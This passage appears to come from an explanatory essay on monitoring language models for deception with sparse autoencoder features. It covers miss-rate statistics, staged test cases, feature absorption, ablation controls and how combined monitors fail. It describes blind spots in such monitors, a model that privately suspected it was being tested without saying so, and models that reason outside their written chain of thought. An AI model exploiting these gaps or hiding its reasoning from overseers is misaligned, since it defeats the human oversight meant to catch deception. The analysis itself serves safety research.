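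BERT is an old model, and SAEs were partly a response to neurons that respond to several things. Modern pipelines also show the explainer weaker activations, which makes it harder to mistake one part of a feature's activity for the whole. The risk remains because most scoring texts still come from web pages, books and articles, while a monitor might have to process long records of an AI agent editing files and running programs. A feature could respond both to lying characters in novels and to error messages in program logs. The label "deception" would then score very well on the novels but produce many false alarms on the logs.

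A team can test for the illusion by running the feature on records from the system it wants to monitor and having someone write a new label without seeing the old one. If the new label is "failed commands", the old score is no reason to trust the alarm. If the new label is also "deception", the team has better evidence than it could get from scoring the original label on another 10,000 novels.

### Silence

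Suppose the company reports that the "deception" feature stayed inactive throughout its safety tests and concludes that the model did not deceive anyone. The score of 0.95 gives this claim almost no support, because the detection test is unlikely to include deception that the feature misses. Researchers choose 100 of the texts because the feature is active on them, so only the 100 random inactive texts could contain deception that it missed. If one text in 10,000 contains such deception, the chance that the test includes one is about 1%, and that text would lower the score by only 0.005.

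The missing figure is the miss rate, the share of deceptive cases in which the feature stays inactive. To estimate it, researchers have to start from cases they know to be deceptive and check whether the feature is active on them. The formula that earlier limited the false-positive rate after a perfect score on a small test works here too. To say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below r, they need n independent cases without a miss, where

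n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r), or roughly 3/r

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed if the feature misses none | Cases needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

It takes about 300 deceptive cases without a miss to show that the feature misses fewer than 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. A feature whose true miss rate is below 1% can easily fail the first test. If the rate is 0.5%, the feature has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. A team that wants a reasonable chance of passing needs either a much better feature or a larger test that allows a few misses.

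Ordinary text is a poor source of deception cases. If one text in 10,000 contains relevant deception, people would have to check about 3 million texts to find 300 cases and 300 million to find 30,000. Most of the deception they found would involve people lying to one another, whereas the claim is about a model misleading its user. The model's own conversations are more relevant, but successful deception is hard to recognise in them.

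Researchers can produce many cases with known answers by staging the deception, for example by telling a model to lie or training it to. But the safety argument then also depends on the feature responding to staged deception as it would to deception that nobody asked for. When a model is told to lie, its activity may represent the instruction itself, and the feature might respond to that. If the feature detected thirty thousand instructed lies without a miss, that would be strong evidence that it detects instructed lies, but much weaker evidence that it would detect deception by a model that learned during ordinary training to hide its mistakes.

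Staged cases are also seldom independent. Suppose a team writes ten scenarios and has a language model produce 30 versions of each. If versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5 in whether the feature misses them, the 300 cases are worth only

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19 independent cases

Finding no misses in 19 independent cases only shows that the miss rate is below about 15%. Writing 30 more versions of each scenario would hardly help, but writing new scenarios would.

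### When the dictionary lacks the concept

A feature can't respond to a kind of deception that the SAE represents with other features or doesn't represent at all. Monitoring every feature with a related label would help only if the SAE has features for all the relevant kinds of deception. SAEs often fail to recover all the known features in artificial data, and there is similar evidence from language models. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. About a third of the larger SAE's features had no counterpart in the smaller one. Someone relying on the smaller SAE couldn't have told from its labels and scores which concepts it left out.

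Even a concept in the dictionary can go unnoticed. In feature absorption, a specialised feature activates instead of a general one in some cases where the general one should apply. An SAE might have a "deception" feature and a separate feature for made-up test results. Whenever a model invents test results, the separate feature may be active and the "deception" feature inactive. The SAE has lost no information, but a monitor that reads only the "deception" feature misses the invented results. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

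A monitor could raise an alarm when any of 20 related features is active, which would reduce misses but cause more false alarms. If each feature is wrongly active in 0.1% of honest conversations, the monitor could raise a false alarm in up to 2% of them. This approach works only if the information is among the 20 features.

The DeepMind experiment suggests that some of the information may be lost altogether. The team trained linear probes on the activity the SAE had rebuilt and compared them with probes on the original activity. On prompts like those in training, the AUC was only about 0.002 lower. On new kinds of prompt, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the version trained further on chat data. The probe on the original activity was almost perfect, so these losses can't be due to a lack of information in the model. The losses were also larger on the new kinds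 of prompt, and a monitor would need to work on attacks that nobody had seen before.

*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as being optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." One confirmed case is enough to show that a model deceives, but tests that find no deception can't rule it out, however many are run.

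But how much we can infer from the feature's inactivity depends on its miss rate, the share of deceptive conversations in which it is inactive. Suppose the feature is inactive in 99% of honest conversations. If its miss rate is 10%, inactivity divides the odds of deception by about ten, which is useful evidence about a conversation. If its miss rate is 70%, inactivity divides the odds by only 1.4. The pessimism seems right for the case that matters most, a new form of deception in a capable model, because nobody has examples to measure the miss rate from.

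### Removing the feature

A company might go further and remove the "deception" feature, hoping the model will stop deceiving people. A detection test doesn't intervene on the model, so showing that the removal works requires the causal tests described in the last section, run specifically on deceptive behaviour.

These tests require a control that is easy to forget. An SAE never rebuilds a model's activity exactly, so the activity x is the sum of the rebuilt version and an error. If researchers replace x with a rebuilt version that lacks the feature, they delete the error too, and this may change the model's behaviour by itself. Suppose they get these invented results:

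| Activity passed on to later layers | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 40% |
| Rebuilt, with the feature | 15% |
| Rebuilt, without the feature | 10% |

Someone who compared only the first and last rows would credit the feature with a drop of 30 percentage points. But 25 of those points come from using the rebuilt activity, perhaps because the model became worse at everything, including deception. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error in place. With the feature's activation written as f(x) and its direction as d, the edited activity is

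x′ = x − f(x)d

This subtracts only the feature's own contribution, although the result may still be unlike any activity the model produces naturally. They also recommend comparing the edit with others of the same size and measuring its effects on unrelated tasks. If removing an arbitrary feature with an equally large contribution reduces deception just as much, the label "deception" does not explain the result.

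The claim that the behaviour is gone depends on sample size, just as the claim that a feature is silent does. If the model gives no deceptive answers in 300 independent scenarios that used to produce them, the rate in such scenarios is probably below 1%. The team has to judge the model's answers directly. It can't use the feature to detect deception, because removing the feature guarantees its silence, and the removal might also affect a monitor built on closely related features.

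A successful test covers only the conditions that the team tried. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention can show that changing some activity changes how often a model refuses, but not that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks. Similarly, a model could have another way of deceiving that the test scenarios don't trigger. Further training might also restore the deception through other features, which is presumably one reason Lamsiyah and colleagues count persistence among the stronger kinds of evidence for control.

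A feature's label may not be enough to decide whether it is the right one to remove. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) report a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. If that finding holds, a "deception" feature with a modest agreement score and strong connections could be a better candidate for removal than one with a score of 0.95 and hardly any connections.

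### How developers use internal evidence now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after its results on harmful intent and similar findings by others. It kept SAEs as one of its tools, mainly for exploring puzzling behaviour. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a wider turn from reverse-engineering models to the practical tasks discussed in the last section. In a companion post, the team says that interpretability can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding. Its *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* lists auditing models for misalignment and improving monitoring among the uses of interpretability.

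*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift and now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

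*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model under study describes a piece of the model's internal activity in ordinary language, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activity accurately. The description covers everything active in the model at one point in a text, while an SAE label describes one feature across many texts.

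The accuracy of the rebuilt activity resembles an agreement score and has similar limits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. It could in principle produce wording that carries the right information between two copies of one model but misleads a human reader. In their tests, the descriptions do become more informative during training, which is some evidence against this worry.

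Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The team used the descriptions as leads, then checked its findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt and applying other interpretability techniques, and relied on that evidence for its conclusion. The team also tested the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and AI agents with the tool beat the baselines at finding out what was wrong. The claim about leads needs this kind of trial, though a planted problem may be easier to find than a natural one.

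Interest in internal evidence is growing partly because other evidence is getting weaker. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to Lindsey, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In a UK AI Security Institute report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Better internal monitors are therefore more urgent, but an alarm from the "deception" feature is no more likely to be right.

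### One imperfect method among several

Internal evidence should not have to support a safety claim on its own before it is used, since no other method meets that standard either. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) say in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that every known oversight method lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed, and they recommend monitoring the chain of thought alongside existing methods. The same reasoning applies to a monitor based on features. It may catch misbehaviour when the written reasoning looks innocent, and using it this way does not require claiming that the absence of an alert proves anything.

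How much it adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the other methods. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 10% of deceptive cases and a feature misses 20%. If their failures are independent, only 2% of cases escape both. In general, with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that escapes both is

m₁m₂ + ρ √( m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂) )

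If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12, or 8% of cases. Adding the feature barely improves on the 10% that the other monitor misses alone, and its false alarms still take up the team's time. A feature that misses 40% of cases, but independently of the other monitor, would do better, because both would miss only 4%.

The two monitors may fail somewhat independently, since a model can leave something out of its written reasoning while its internal activity still reflects it. But they may also miss the same cases, because one language model may have labelled the feature, chosen the test cases and read the chain of thought, and it could overlook the same unusual kind of deception each time. A team can find out how much the failures overlap only by running both monitors on the same deceptive cases and counting how many both miss.

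An extra source of evidence doesn't always help. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether SAE features could improve a set of ordinary classifiers. The features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but combinations that included them did not consistently beat combinations of the ordinary classifiers alone. The ordinary classifiers already had access to the same internal activity as the SAE, so its features may have added little new information. A feature might add more to a monitor that uses only the model's words.

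*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. Adding a monitor can make a system less safe if people relax other checks in response. Suppose the company used to have people read a random 2% of all conversations and now has them read only those that activate the feature. It will probably find more deception of the kind the feature detects. But it will have given up its only way of discovering the kinds the feature misses, so it should keep some of the random reading.
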